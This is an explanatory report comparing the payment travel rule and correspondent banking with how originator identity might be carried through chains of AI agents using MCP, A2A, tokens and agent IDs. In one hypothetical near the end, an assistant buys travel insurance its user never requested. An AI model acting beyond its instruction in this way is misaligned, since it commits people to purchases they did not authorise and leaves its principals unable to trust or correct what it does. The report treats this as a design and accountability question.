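# Carrying originator identity through chains of intermediary AI agents

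## How payments and agent tasks pass through intermediaries

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, online services or other agents. When agents pass work to one another, a request can go through several programs, belonging to several companies, before it reaches the service that acts on it. That service may have no way of knowing whose request it was. The originator is the person or organisation whose instruction starts the task. An intermediary is any agent that receives the task and passes it on. The receiving service is the service at the end, which does something with real effects. The whole sequence is called a delegation chain.

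A payment from one country to another often goes through a bank that has never dealt with the payer. Governments responded with what banks call the travel rule, which requires data about the payer and the recipient to travel with the payment. This rule is the obvious precedent for having agents carry similar data. How well it fits depends on how similar the two kinds of chain are, so this section follows one of each from end to end.

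### A payment through a correspondent bank

Suppose a customer in Kenya owes 500 US dollars to a guesthouse owner in Peru. Her bank cannot send dollars directly into the Peruvian banking system. The Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* describes currencies as closed loops, meaning that one country's payment system does not normally connect to another's and no money physically crosses the border. Banks get around this by holding accounts with each other. If the Kenyan bank had an account at the Peruvian bank, a message and a few bookkeeping entries would be enough. Often no such account exists, so the two banks need a third bank where both have accounts. The third bank is called the correspondent bank, and a bank that uses its services is called a respondent bank.

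A diagram in the CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) breaks such a payment into small steps. (The CPMI, or Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, is an international committee of central banks.) With the Kenyan bank as A, the correspondent as B and the Peruvian bank as C, and leaving out the fee that each bank takes, the steps are roughly these:

1. Bank A takes $500 from the customer's account and adjusts its own record of its dealings with bank B.
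2. Bank A sends bank B a payment message.
3. Bank B takes $500 from the account that bank A holds with it and adds $500 to the account that bank C holds with it.
4. Bank B sends bank C a payment message.
5. Bank C adjusts its own records and adds $500 to the guesthouse owner's account.

Bank B records two entries on its books, one for bank A and one for bank C. Neither entry identifies the customer, so bank B can learn her name only from bank A's message.

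Bank B, the correspondent, knows bank A, the respondent, in some detail. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), a correspondent bank looks into a respondent's business, owners, home supervision and controls against money laundering before taking it on, and the correspondent's senior management has to approve the relationship. The respondent is responsible for checking its own customers. The correspondent has no general duty to check them too, or to keep a copy of the respondent's files on them. The *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rules out any requirement for banks to "know their customers' customers". The FATF was trying to end years of confusion, in which some banks believed they had this duty.

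Scale is one reason for this division of labour. According to the same guidance, a large international bank typically acts as correspondent for thousands of other banks. It usually has no dealings with their customers, so it cannot ask them for identity documents. The Wolfsberg Group (2022), an association of large international banks, states that the correspondent "will not be in a position to verify identity", or to understand fully what a given payment is for.

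So bank B gets the customer's name secondhand. It can check the name against sanctions lists, which name the people and organisations it is legally barred from dealing with. It can also notice when the name field holds nothing useful, such as "one of my customers" (the Basel Committee's example), and ask bank A for more information. But it cannot verify the name independently, so it relies on bank A having checked it.

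Real chains can be longer. According to the Bank of England, a payment needs more correspondents when the pair of currencies is less common. Each correspondent runs its own checks under its own country's law, sometimes on data collected to satisfy another country's law. Bank A may also be sending payments for smaller banks that bank B has never examined, a practice called nesting.

### Ana's hotel booking

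Ana asks her assistant agent to book a hotel for at most EUR 200. The assistant does not book hotels itself, so it hires another company's travel agent program. The travel agent program calls a booking sub-agent, which only reserves rooms, and the sub-agent contacts the hotel's reservation service. Ana is the originator and the hotel's service is the receiving service. The three agents between them are intermediaries, and each handover from one to the next is a hop.

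This invented scenario follows a real pattern. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, describes companies in finance, healthcare and corporate IT whose agents start their own sub-agents and act across organisational boundaries without a person watching each step.

Now suppose that none of the agents passes on anything about Ana. The hotel's service receives something like this:

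- a request for one room for one night at EUR 185
- a valid credential that belongs to the booking sub-agent

A hotel will usually want a guest name as well, and the sub-agent may supply one. But the guest may not be the person who ordered the room. The hotel also relies entirely on the sub-agent for the name, and the sub-agent relies entirely on the travel agent program.

If the price were EUR 260, above Ana's limit, the request would look just as valid to the hotel. Some agent in the chain would have lost or ignored the limit, but the hotel could not tell, because it never received the limit. The hotel is also in a weaker position than bank B in the Kenyan payment, because bank B had at least examined the bank that sent the message. The hotel may know the sub-agent as little more than a registered account, and it may never have heard of the company behind Ana's assistant.

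For an ordinary prepaid booking, the hotel may not care who the originator is. The originator matters when the receiving service's decision depends on who is asking. The service may want to refuse, as a bank does when a payer appears on a sanctions list, or as a hotel might with a guest who wrecked a room last year. It may need to limit what it does: a service that could see Ana's EUR 200 ceiling would turn down the EUR 260 room even after every earlier agent had let the price through. It may have to investigate. If forty bookings arrive through the same sub-agent and all forty guests fail to appear, the hotel will want to know whether forty people changed their minds or one person made all the bookings in bad faith. Finally, it may have to assign responsibility to a person or organisation. An AI agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and acts on authority that a person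 or organisation gave it, so somebody else has to pay the no-show fee. The hotel could charge the sub-agent's operator, but it would still be unable to recognise the guest it had barred.

### MCP and A2A

Agents from different companies need an agreed way to communicate, and two open protocols are now in wide use. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A (Agent2Agent) connects independent agents to each other. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant that has run short of an ingredient. The restaurant's manager agent reads the stock system through MCP, then uses A2A to deal with suppliers' agents, which can quote a price or suggest a substitute.

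Ana's booking divides in much the same way. Her assistant might use MCP to look up free dates in her calendar and A2A to give the job to the travel agent program. The last hop, to the hotel, could use either protocol. MCP suits a reservation system offered as a simple tool with fixed inputs and outputs, while A2A suits a hotel agent that can reply with a question such as "no doubles left, would a twin do?"

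An A2A exchange starts with an agent card, a file in which an agent's operator publishes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. Ana's assistant reads the travel agent program's card and sends a message that describes the job. The travel agent program can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier and a status such as working, waiting for input or completed. The assistant can follow the status but, according to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It may therefore never learn that a booking sub-agent exists. The sub-agent has only the information about Ana that the travel agent program has given it.

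Neither protocol is niche. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP developer kits a month, four times the level at the start of the year, though downloads are only a loose guide to how many people use the kits. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and gives examples of live use, including Huawei's phone assistant, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. The foundation hosts both protocols and has an interest in presenting them well, but the Huawei example is concrete, and it shows the first hop of a chain like Ana's.

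### Proving who is calling and what it may do

When the booking sub-agent contacts the hotel, the hotel's service has to check separately who the caller is (authentication) and what it may do (authorisation). The sub-agent can prove which program it is and still have no right to spend EUR 260.

Many of these proofs rest on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer's software uses the secret key and the exact contents of a document to compute a short value, which it attaches to the document. Anyone with the public key can check that the value fits the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A2A supports signatures on agent cards to guard against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the wrong place. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare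 explains that a signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it, and that whether to trust that holder is a separate decision. Similarly, if a signed note read "Ana allows up to EUR 200", the hotel could be sure that nobody had changed the figure, but it would still need some way to connect the key to Ana.

An access token is data that a program presents to show what it may do and for whom. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a desktop assistant to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store. The file store rejects the assistant's first request because it has no token, and directs the assistant to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for that store. The user logs in there and approves the access. The authorisation server then gives the assistant a token that works only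 at this file store, preferably for a short time and only for reading. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the file store checks it each time.

That token lets the assistant act with authority that belongs to the user. She approves once, but the assistant may still be making calls hundreds of requests later, in situations she didn't anticipate.

Unlike that single-hop errand, Ana's booking has several hops. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification forbids the easy solution, which is for each agent to hand her token to the next. A server must accept only tokens meant for itself. It may not forward a caller's token to another service and must instead obtain its own credential for that service. These rules exist because, if one token worked along the whole chain, any party that handled it could reuse it elsewhere, and a server could use a caller's authority for things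 the caller had no right to do.

The rule can cause Ana's identity to be lost at the next hop, because a fresh credential identifies the program that obtained it and names her only if someone arranges for that. Her identity can also be lost in A2A, for a different reason. Under A2A's documentation, messages between agents carry no user or client identity, which goes instead in the HTTP headers, the technical lines that accompany a web request. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a later version of the same guidance, keeps this arrangement. The headers may identify a person, a program or both, depending on how the companies involved have set things up. If they identify only programs, the hotel's service can authenticate its caller, confirm that the caller may book rooms, and take the reservation without any indication that Ana is involved.

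## What payment rules require of each institution in the chain

In the payment from Kenya to Peru, bank B learned the customer's name only because bank A put it in the message. Bank A has to do this under Recommendation 16, the FATF standard that contains the travel rule. The standard binds banks only once governments write it into national law, and the FATF assesses how well governments have done so.

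FATF (2025) announced the current version in June 2025, after two public consultations, and it takes full effect by the end of 2030. The previous version covered "wire transfers" and suited payments in which the bank that held a customer's money also sent it. Now a customer may instruct a wallet app or a money-transfer firm while a bank elsewhere holds the money. The revised version applies to any "payment or value transfer" and classifies companies as financial institutions by what they do, whatever their legal form.

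In June 2026, FATF (2026) opened a consultation on guidance for applying the revision, with responses due by 21 August. *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* creates no duties of its own and may change in places before it is final, but it covers many of the awkward cases, such as a payment that starts as dollars and becomes crypto-assets on the way.

### The required data

Cross-border payments need more data than domestic ones, and large payments need more than small ones. Each country may set a threshold, which can be no higher than 1,000 US dollars or euros. For cross-border payments, FATF gives these requirements:

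| Data that must travel | Below the threshold | At or above it: originator | At or above it: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes, for both | Yes | Yes |
| Account number, or a unique transaction reference if there is no account | Yes, for both | Yes | Yes |
| Address | No | Postal address, or country and town if no standardised address exists | Country and town, or the nearest alternative |
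| Date of birth | No | Yes, for a person; the year alone if the full date is unavailable | No |
| Identifier for a company or other organisation | No | Yes, if one exists | Yes, if one exists |

The identifier can be a business identifier code (BIC), an official number such as a tax number, or a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which anyone can look up in a public register.

For payments at or above the threshold, the ordering institution, which takes the originator's instruction, must verify that the originator's data is accurate. The FATF distinguishes this from the fuller identity check that a bank makes when it takes on a customer. For an existing customer, the bank can rely on its own records, provided that the data agrees with them, the bank reasonably believes them to be right, and the entry is in a valid format. For an occasional customer, the bank must check the data against reliable,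 independent sources for every payment. The ordering institution does not have to verify the recipient's data. Below the threshold, it does not have to verify the originator's data either, unless it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

The table includes fallbacks because many people cannot supply the standard data. Some live where streets have no names, and some have no birth certificate. FATF would accept a description such as "the yellow house next to the market" as confirmation of where a customer lives if somebody with local knowledge can tie it to a particular town. A payment that uses a permitted fallback counts as complete, and FATF wants supervisors to discourage banks from treating it as defective. If the message has no room for all of a person's given names, the first one and the family name are enough.

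A transaction reference used in place of an account number must lead to the complete customer and transaction records, so a date and an amount are not enough. Some account numbers are virtual, meaning they are aliases for another account, possibly at a different institution. Other banks usually cannot tell a virtual number from an ordinary one. The revised standard allows virtual numbers but requires the payment message to make clear which institution holds the account and in which country.

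ISO 20022, the international message format that many payment systems now use, has separate fields for the party that receives the money and the party on whose behalf it receives it. If a marketplace collects a payment for one of its merchants, the payer's bank can enter the marketplace as "creditor" and the merchant as "ultimate creditor". The paying side has a matching "ultimate debtor" field. These fields show that one party is acting for another only if someone fills them in.

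Domestic payments need to carry only an account number or transaction reference for the originator, as long as the ordering institution can supply the rest of the originator data within three business days of a request. If it cannot, the message must include the fuller data.

### Duties at each stage

The ordering institution has the strictest duties. It must collect the required data, verify the originator's details, include all the data in the payment message and keep records for at least five years. It must not carry out a payment that fails to meet the requirements. For example, if a customer gives a recipient's name but no account number or town, the bank must suspend the payment while it asks for the missing details, and it must not send the payment if the customer cannot provide them.

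An intermediary institution must pass on all the required data it receives "without alteration", in FATF's words. When it cannot, for example because the last part of a cross-border payment runs through an old domestic system with too few fields, it must keep a record of everything it received for at least five years. The next institution will not see the missing data in the message, but the record lets an investigator find it.

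The intermediary must also take reasonable measures to spot cross-border payments with missing data. Software that checks for blank fields would count, and so would sampling payments after the event, which means that some gaps come to light only once the money has moved. When an intermediary does find a gap in time, it decides what to do according to the risk:

- It may execute the payment if the gap is minor, such as a long name that an old system has cut short.
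- It may suspend the payment if the gap is worrying but an answer from the previous bank could settle the matter.
- It may reject the payment if the missing data creates a serious risk, for instance when the same ordering institution keeps leaving data out and gives no good reason.

The standard does not require an intermediary to reject every payment with incomplete information, or to check whether the information is true. A false name in a complete message can therefore pass through an intermediary that has fully complied with the standard.

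An institution can have these duties without handling the money. In some money-transfer networks, including some hawala networks, firms pass on payment instructions and settle with each other later. A firm in the middle of such a network is still an intermediary if it receives and transmits the data that goes with a payment. A company that only supplies financial institutions with a messaging system has no duties under Recommendation 16, though the FATF encourages it to build systems that can carry all the required fields.

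The beneficiary institution, which pays the recipient, also checks for missing data and makes the same kind of risk-based decision. Because the recipient is its own customer, it must verify her identity for cross-border payments at or above the threshold, unless it has already done so. It must keep that information for at least five years.

The 2025 revision also requires institutions to detect payments headed to the wrong person because of fraud or error. Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three methods, of which an institution must use at least one: comparing the recipient's name with the account number, monitoring accounts and transactions for signs of a problem, or comparing the recipient's data with the results of a check made before the payment was sent. The FATF treats a match as a matter of degree, so a slightly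 different spelling need not stop a payment.

### A payment of $1,500 through three banks

The $500 payment in the Kenyan example falls below a $1,000 threshold, so it needs only two names and two account numbers. Suppose the same customer, Grace Wanjiru, books a longer stay and owes the guesthouse owner, Rosa Quispe, $1,500. Under the revised standard, bank A should send the fuller set of data, but in this example one field arrives empty.

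| Field | Correct entry | Must bank A verify it? | What reaches bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator's name | Grace Wanjiru | Yes | Grace Wanjiru |
| Originator's account | Her account number at bank A | Yes | The same number |
| Originator's address | Her postal address in Nakuru, Kenya | Yes | The same address |
| Originator's date of birth | 12 March 1988 | Yes | Nothing |
| Recipient's name | Rosa Quispe | No | Rosa Quispe |
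| Recipient's account | Her account number at bank C | No | The same number |
| Recipient's location | Cusco, Peru | No | Cusco, Peru |
| Organisation's identifier | None, as both are individuals | No | None |

The last field is empty as well, but that is not a gap, because neither woman is an organisation.

The date of birth could realistically be missing because of the message format. ISO 20022 currently puts date and place of birth in a single element and requires both whenever a bank uses that element. The FATF decided not to require place of birth, because it is hard to verify in some countries, and plans to work on changing the format. Suppose bank A has Grace's date of birth on file but not her place of birth, so its software leaves the whole element blank. Bank A should have caught this before sending anything.

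Bank B's software detects that the date field is blank. If the field had held only "1988" because bank A had no fuller date, the payment would have been complete and bank B would have had no reason to stop it. The sum is modest and bank A's messages are normally in order, so bank B could reasonably let the payment through and ask for the date afterwards. A more cautious bank might hold the money and request the date first. Suppose bank B holds the money and bank A replies with the date. Bank B then sends the full set of data on to bank C. If the same field were blank in hundreds of bank A's payments, bank B would have to raise the problem with bank A and might begin to reject those payments.

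Bank C checks the message again for missing information. It verified Rosa's identity when she opened her account, so it does not need to repeat that. It compares the name in the message with the name on the account, finds that they match, and pays her. If the account belonged to a Luis Mendoza, bank C would have to consider whether Grace had mistyped a digit or a fraudster had given her the wrong number, and decide whether to pay.

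If bank B had let the payment through with the blank, bank C would have found the same gap and could reasonably have made a different decision about it.

### Where a chain starts and ends

All these duties depend on knowing which institution is first in the chain and which is last. Under the revised standard, the chain starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction and ends with the one that holds the recipient's account or gives the recipient cash. A payment is cross-border if the institutions in the chain are not all in the same country.

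The payment chain can therefore start somewhere other than where the money is held. Suppose Grace goes to a money-transfer firm where she has no account and asks it to send $1,500 to Peru, using money from her bank account. The firm is the ordering institution because it took her instruction. Her bank is the one that knows her well, but the ordinary list of fields would not include its name. The revised standard requires the firm to add the bank's name and her account number at the bank. This rule applies to cross-border payments of any size, unless she hands over cash or already has a balance in an account with the firm.

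A payment remains a single chain even if the money changes form along the way. If Grace tells a firm to deliver $1,500 to Rosa, and the firm converts the dollars into crypto-assets and then into Peruvian soles, the chain still starts with Grace and ends with Rosa. A new chain starts only when the originator gives a new instruction. If Grace bought crypto-assets, kept them for a month and then told the provider to send them to Rosa, the transfer to Rosa would be a separate chain. Without this rule, a firm could split a cross-border payment into pieces that each looked domestic and therefore required far less data.

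The principle is clear, but the draft does not seem to apply it quite consistently. If Grace pays the money-transfer firm by card, FATF counts two chains, one from her card issuer to the firm and another from the firm to Rosa's bank, because the card issuer receives its own request to authorise the funding. But as Grace sees it, she has given one instruction, to send money to Peru.

Sometimes a third party delivers the instruction. With a direct debit, for example, a gym's bank asks a member's bank for the monthly fee, and the member may do nothing that month. As long as she has authorised the arrangement, she is still the originator and her bank is still the ordering institution, because her authorisation connects the gym's request to her. In FATF's words, delivery by a third party "does not change the nature of the instruction".

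The scope of the rules remains partly unclear to the banks that must apply them. In *FATF consultatie over aanbeveling 16*, its 2026 response to the consultation, the Belgian banking federation Febelfin asks for a clearer explanation of what counts as a "payment or value transfer". It also asks for more examples of people adding money to accounts and wallets, and of transfers connected with securities.

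### Cover payments, net settlement, batches and card purchases

In the Kenyan payment, the message and the money both go through bank B. In a cover payment, bank A instead sends the customer's payment message straight to bank C and, in parallel, moves the money through bank B. Both the direct message and the one that goes through bank B must carry the originator's and recipient's data. Otherwise bank B would see only the names of the other two banks, not the customers whose payment it is handling.

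In net settlement, by contrast, two firms transfer only the difference between what they owe each other. Suppose a money-transfer firm's customers send $40,000 in one day to the customers of a firm abroad, and the foreign firm's customers send $31,000 back. The first firm can settle the difference with a single bank transfer of $9,000. No customer data has to go with that transfer, because no customer is its originator or recipient. But every payment behind it must still meet the rule, and the two firms have to send each other the data for each one.

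For this exception to apply, the firm must truthfully tell its bank that the $9,000 is a net settlement. FATF does not expect intermediary banks to examine the payments behind such a transfer. It asks supervisors and the institutions at either end to consider what a payment really is, whatever message format it uses, so that nobody passes off a customer's payment as settlement between firms. Transfers that two institutions make purely on their own behalf are also exempt from the data requirements.

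A batch is a set of payments from one originator to many recipients, such as a government paying pensioners who live abroad. Since repeating the originator's details in every payment would serve little purpose, each payment can carry just the originator's account number or a transaction reference, provided that one file accompanying the batch contains all the required data for every payment and that the recipients' data is fully traceable in the country where they are paid.

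Card purchases need the least data. When somebody buys goods or services with a credit, debit or prepaid card, only the card number, or a token that stands in for it, must accompany the payment, however large the purchase and even if the shop is abroad. The names and locations of the card issuer and the merchant's institution must be available on request. This exemption applies only when a financial institution has checked the seller and approved it to take cards, so it does not cover a card payment from one friend to another. It covers adding money to a transport operator's travel card, which can pay only for travel, but not to a digital wallet that can send funds to other people.

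If Ana's assistant paid for her hotel room by card, Recommendation 16 would not require her name to accompany the payment. An investigator could use the card number to identify the issuer and ask it who the cardholder was. Domestic payments can work in much the same way, because the account number leads to a bank that knows the customer. The travel rule therefore combines two designs. In larger cross-border transfers between people, the originator's identity goes with the payment. Card purchases and many domestic payments carry a reference instead, and the identity stays with an institution that can supply it later. The second design reveals less to the institutions along the way, but it is slower and works only if the institution with the records answers.

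### National rules and crypto-assets

Countries apply the standard differently. The US rule, 31 CFR 1010.410(f), requires banks and other financial institutions to include certain information with transfers of $3,000 or more, according to Mayer Brown. That is three times the highest threshold the FATF allows. A $2,000 payment from the United States to Peru would therefore need the full set of data under the revised standard but would fall outside the US rule. The FATF warns that such differences lead to incomplete messages, which then cause queries, delays and rejected payments. It advises banks that face several thresholds to follow the strictest one likely to apply.

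The European Union implements the travel rule through Regulation 2023/1113, which covers both ordinary payments and crypto-asset transfers. Recommendation 16 treats the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as one country. A payment from Lisbon to Helsinki therefore counts as domestic, and the Recommendation lets it carry only an account number if the rest of the required information is available within three business days.

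Payment rules can require a name in the message without requiring banks to check it immediately. Many institutions had understood Recommendation 16 to require real-time screening of each payment against sanctions lists, but the revised standard makes clear that it leaves the method to national rules and industry practice. For instant payments, EU law requires institutions to check their own customers against the lists at least once a day, and as soon as a list changes, instead of screening every payment.

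The FATF extended the travel rule to crypto service providers in 2019, and the EU regulation has applied to them since 30 December 2024. The FATF applies the rule through Recommendation 15, a separate standard on new technologies, with some changes. The FATF treats every crypto-asset transfer as cross-border, so the lighter domestic requirements never apply. The originator's provider also does not have to include the required data in the transfer itself and can send it to the recipient's provider through a separate secure channel.

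## Who counts as the originator when agents act for people

A payment chain starts with the institution that takes the customer's instruction, and that institution has usually checked who the customer is. Ana's booking may have no such institution. The company behind her assistant may know her only by an email address, and several other people and companies play a part in what the assistant does. Before anyone can pass along the originator's identity, they have to agree which of these parties is the originator.

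The originator is whoever gave the instruction that started the task. Commercial law has used a similar idea since 1996, when the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on electronic commerce, a template that countries can copy into their own statutes. The model law (UNCITRAL, 1999) defines the originator of an electronic message as the person who appears to have sent it, or on whose behalf someone appears to have sent it, and excludes anyone acting as an intermediary for that message. Under the official guide, a message generated automatically by a computer originates from the legal entity for which the computer is run, because a computer cannot have rights and obligations. The guide also treats intermediary status as specific to each message, so a company can pass on one message and originate the next.

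Suppose that Ana is driving, so she asks her brother Marco to type the hotel request on her laptop. Five parties could then be mistaken for one another:

- Marco is the user at the keyboard, but he is only delivering Ana's instruction. If he booked a room for himself without telling her, he would be the originator, and the hotel would see exactly the same account.
- Ana is the account holder. She is also the originator here, but only because she asked for the room. A valid login shows that somebody controls the account, as Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, points out, and does not prove that a human performed the action.
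- The assistant's operator runs the software but did not ask for a room. It would be the originator of a test booking that it made to check its own system.
- The model's developer may not know that the booking exists.
- The agent picked the hotel and sent the request, but software cannot be the originator of anything.

The law does not always identify the same person. In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted another model law, on contracts made by automated systems. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide to this law, that is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. Most of these point to Ana, who set the price limit and gets the room. But the guide also says that the person using a system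 may be acting for somebody else, and that the ordinary law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another, then determines the consequences. A court could therefore treat Marco as the user and still hold Ana to the booking.

### Four meanings of "agent identity"

Identifying an agent does not necessarily identify the originator. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a recent discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Engineers there acknowledged that they have often blurred the identity of a piece of software with that of one running copy of it. "Agent identity" can also refer to the company that runs the software or to the person it serves. The hotel could use each of the four differently:

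| Identity of | In Ana's booking | What the hotel could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model behind the booking sub-agent, and its version | Take more care with a model that is known to be easy to manipulate |
| The running instance | The one copy of the sub-agent that is handling this request | Block that copy if it malfunctions and leave the others alone |
| The operator | The company that runs the sub-agent | Complain, send a bill or refuse all of that company's agents |
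| The person served | Ana | Apply her price limit, turn away a barred guest or ask her whether she made the request |

The model is the least specific of these, because two companies can run the same model with different instructions and tools. Developers often publish a description of a model, known as a model card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the card doesn't prove that the model running is the one it describes.

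*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed proposal for identifying the running instance. It treats an instance as roughly one chat session, since two sessions with the same system can behave differently if, say, an attacker has hijacked one of them. Each instance would have a unique identifier with attached information such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and links to any instances that created it or that it created. If an agent began spamming several discussion forums, each forum could cancel its access, but the agent could move on to other sites. With a common ID, the forums could all report the same instance to the company running it, which could shut it down.

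This works only if the IDs are hard to fake. Chan and colleagues suggest that the issuer sign each ID, so nobody can invent one, and bind it to the instance's output, so nobody can attach a good agent's ID to a bad agent. Even a genuine instance ID shows which program is calling but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

Some operators already sign their agents' web traffic, which lets a service check where a request came from. But one agent may act for thousands of people, as Loosemore notes, so a hotel cannot tell from the operator's signature which of them wants a room. Many agents don't even have their own identity. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A service that receives a shared key cannot tell which agent is using it.

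Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, a draft submitted to the IETF, warns that putting all this information into a single credential with a single label can imply more authority or accountability than the receiver can verify. For example, a token might carry the operator's valid signature and the name "Ana", which the operator copied from a sign-up form. The hotel might take the name as verified, although the signature proves only that the operator wrote it.

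### Five hard cases

Ana's booking is simple in one respect, which is that one person gave one instruction for one task. Many agents work under messier arrangements.

Priya buys supplies for a furniture maker and asks the company's purchasing agent to order forty desk lamps. The company is the originator, because Priya gives the instruction on its behalf, and her use of its agent does not start a new chain. The lamp supplier mainly needs to know which company is ordering and whether the agent may commit it to the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a way to check whether the agent has that authority. The authority would come from the same company record that sets out what human staff may do. Each order would reserve part of a spending limit before going through, so two agents could not both spend the last EUR 1,000 of a budget.

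Inside the company, however, Priya's identity matters. The payroll system should not give her agent the salary data it would give the finance director's agent. If she uses the purchasing agent to book her own holiday, she becomes the originator, even though the account and the operator are unchanged. The supplier or travel company may not be able to tell these situations apart without evidence of whether she is acting for the company or for herself.

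A long delay between the instruction and the action makes little difference to who counts as the originator. Suppose that in March, Ana tells her agent to book a room on 1 September for up to EUR 200, and on that date a timer starts the agent while she is asleep. Ana is still the only originator, and the chain is still the one she started in March, because a timer does not give instructions. The 1996 model law takes a similar approach, treating a message as the originator's if it comes from a system programmed on the originator's behalf to operate automatically. If the cheapest room costs EUR 230 and the agent asks Ana to approve it, her approval is a new instruction, so it makes sense to start a new chain there.

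The delay does affect whether her instruction is still in force, since she may have cancelled the trip in July. South (2025) describes a related problem in companies in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. An agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's accounts and equipment will outlast the short-lived token from the session in which somebody started it. South recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity, separate from that of the person who started it. This also helps if that person leaves the company halfway through, since the company remains the originator. But an attacker who steals a lasting identity can misuse it for longer.

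The originator is harder to identify when an agent serves several people at once. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. Suppose Ben, a junior colleague, asks what the design team costs. Ben is the originator, or the company is if he is asking as part of his job. But the agent reads the salary database with the CFO's permissions, so if the database receives only her identity, it may release figures that Ben has no right to see.

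Naming Ben would help but would not be enough, because everyone in the channel can read the answer. The agent should use only the permissions that all the members share, and South finds no popular protocol that supports this. A task can also have several originators. If Ana and a friend jointly ask an agent to rent them a holiday flat, both are originators, and recording only the one who typed the message would leave out someone whose agreement matters.

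Now suppose the booking sub-agent combines Ana's request with those of two strangers to get a group rate. The price limits are EUR 200, EUR 150 and EUR 300, and the sub-agent reserves three rooms at EUR 180 each. The total of EUR 540 is below the combined limit of EUR 650, but one guest is paying EUR 30 more than he allowed. The hotel cannot detect this if it receives one merged request with only the combined limit. The merged request has three originators, and it does not start a new chain, because none of them has given a new instruction. Each person's limit should stay attached to that person's room.

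If the sub-agent's operator instead buys the three rooms at its own risk and resells them, the operator is the originator of the bulk purchase, and each resale belongs to a separate chain that starts with a guest. The hotel would see three rooms and one buyer either way, so it would depend on the operator to describe the arrangement honestly. Chan and colleagues suggest that when a user combines several AI instances into one system, the combined system should get a new ID that links to the IDs of its parts. A merged booking could similarly have its own reference, with links to the three original requests.

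Finally, an agent may do something that nobody asked for. Suppose Ana's assistant reads the hotel's cancellation policy before booking. She never mentioned that step, but it serves her instruction and belongs to the same chain. If the assistant also buys her travel insurance for EUR 40, it has gone beyond the instruction. Naming Ana as the originator of that purchase would falsely record that she requested it.

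The law still tends to hold someone responsible. Under the 2024 model law, an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that an action is attributable to someone. Under an optional article, however, the insurer could not rely on the purchase if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the insurer knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Attribution under this law determines who is responsible for a contract, not who gave an instruction. By the definition used for originators, nobody originated the insurance purchase, so it began a new chain without an originator. An accurate record would show that the agent was serving Ana, that her instruction did not cover the purchase, and which operator should explain it.

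It will often be unclear whether an agent's action is a helpful step or an unrequested task. "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" might or might not include insurance. Recording the instruction in a form that software can check can reduce the uncertainty. South describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this for purchases. The user signs a statement of what she wants, and the agent may approve a specific purchase on her behalf only if that purchase precisely meets the statement's conditions. This would settle the insurance case if Ana's statement covered only a hotel room, but it would not help much if she had signed something as vague as "sort out my trip".

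### Naming the person, the operator or both

Even when there is a clear originator, people disagree about whether the receiving service should learn who it is.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying an agent's actions to a specific human. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has given it the necessary permissions. The user would log in with an identity provider, register the agent there and sign a delegation that links the agent's identity to the user's.

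Their reasons are partly legal. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by what a representative does if outsiders reasonably believed that the representative had permission. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this to AI agents, but proof of the actual permission would reduce the need to judge by appearances. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. This supports the view that a person or company must answer for an agent, though here it was the company that deployed the chatbot, not the customer using it.

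A person's name is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would allow the link to a person to be just an email account, which may be enough to book a restaurant table but would not satisfy a bank.

Chan and colleagues come closer to identifying only the operator. They think attaching a user's identity to an agent's ID may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company uses AI to control critical infrastructure. Even then, they think perhaps only public authorities should see it. The user would still be traceable, though. In one of their scenarios, a fraudster's agent uses several AI companies to create sub-agents that make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. Police follow the links back to the original agent and then, possibly with a warrant, get the user's identity from the company that ran it.

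As with a card purchase, this works only if the company that holds the name answers questions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some operators may not respond. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer has no outside operator.

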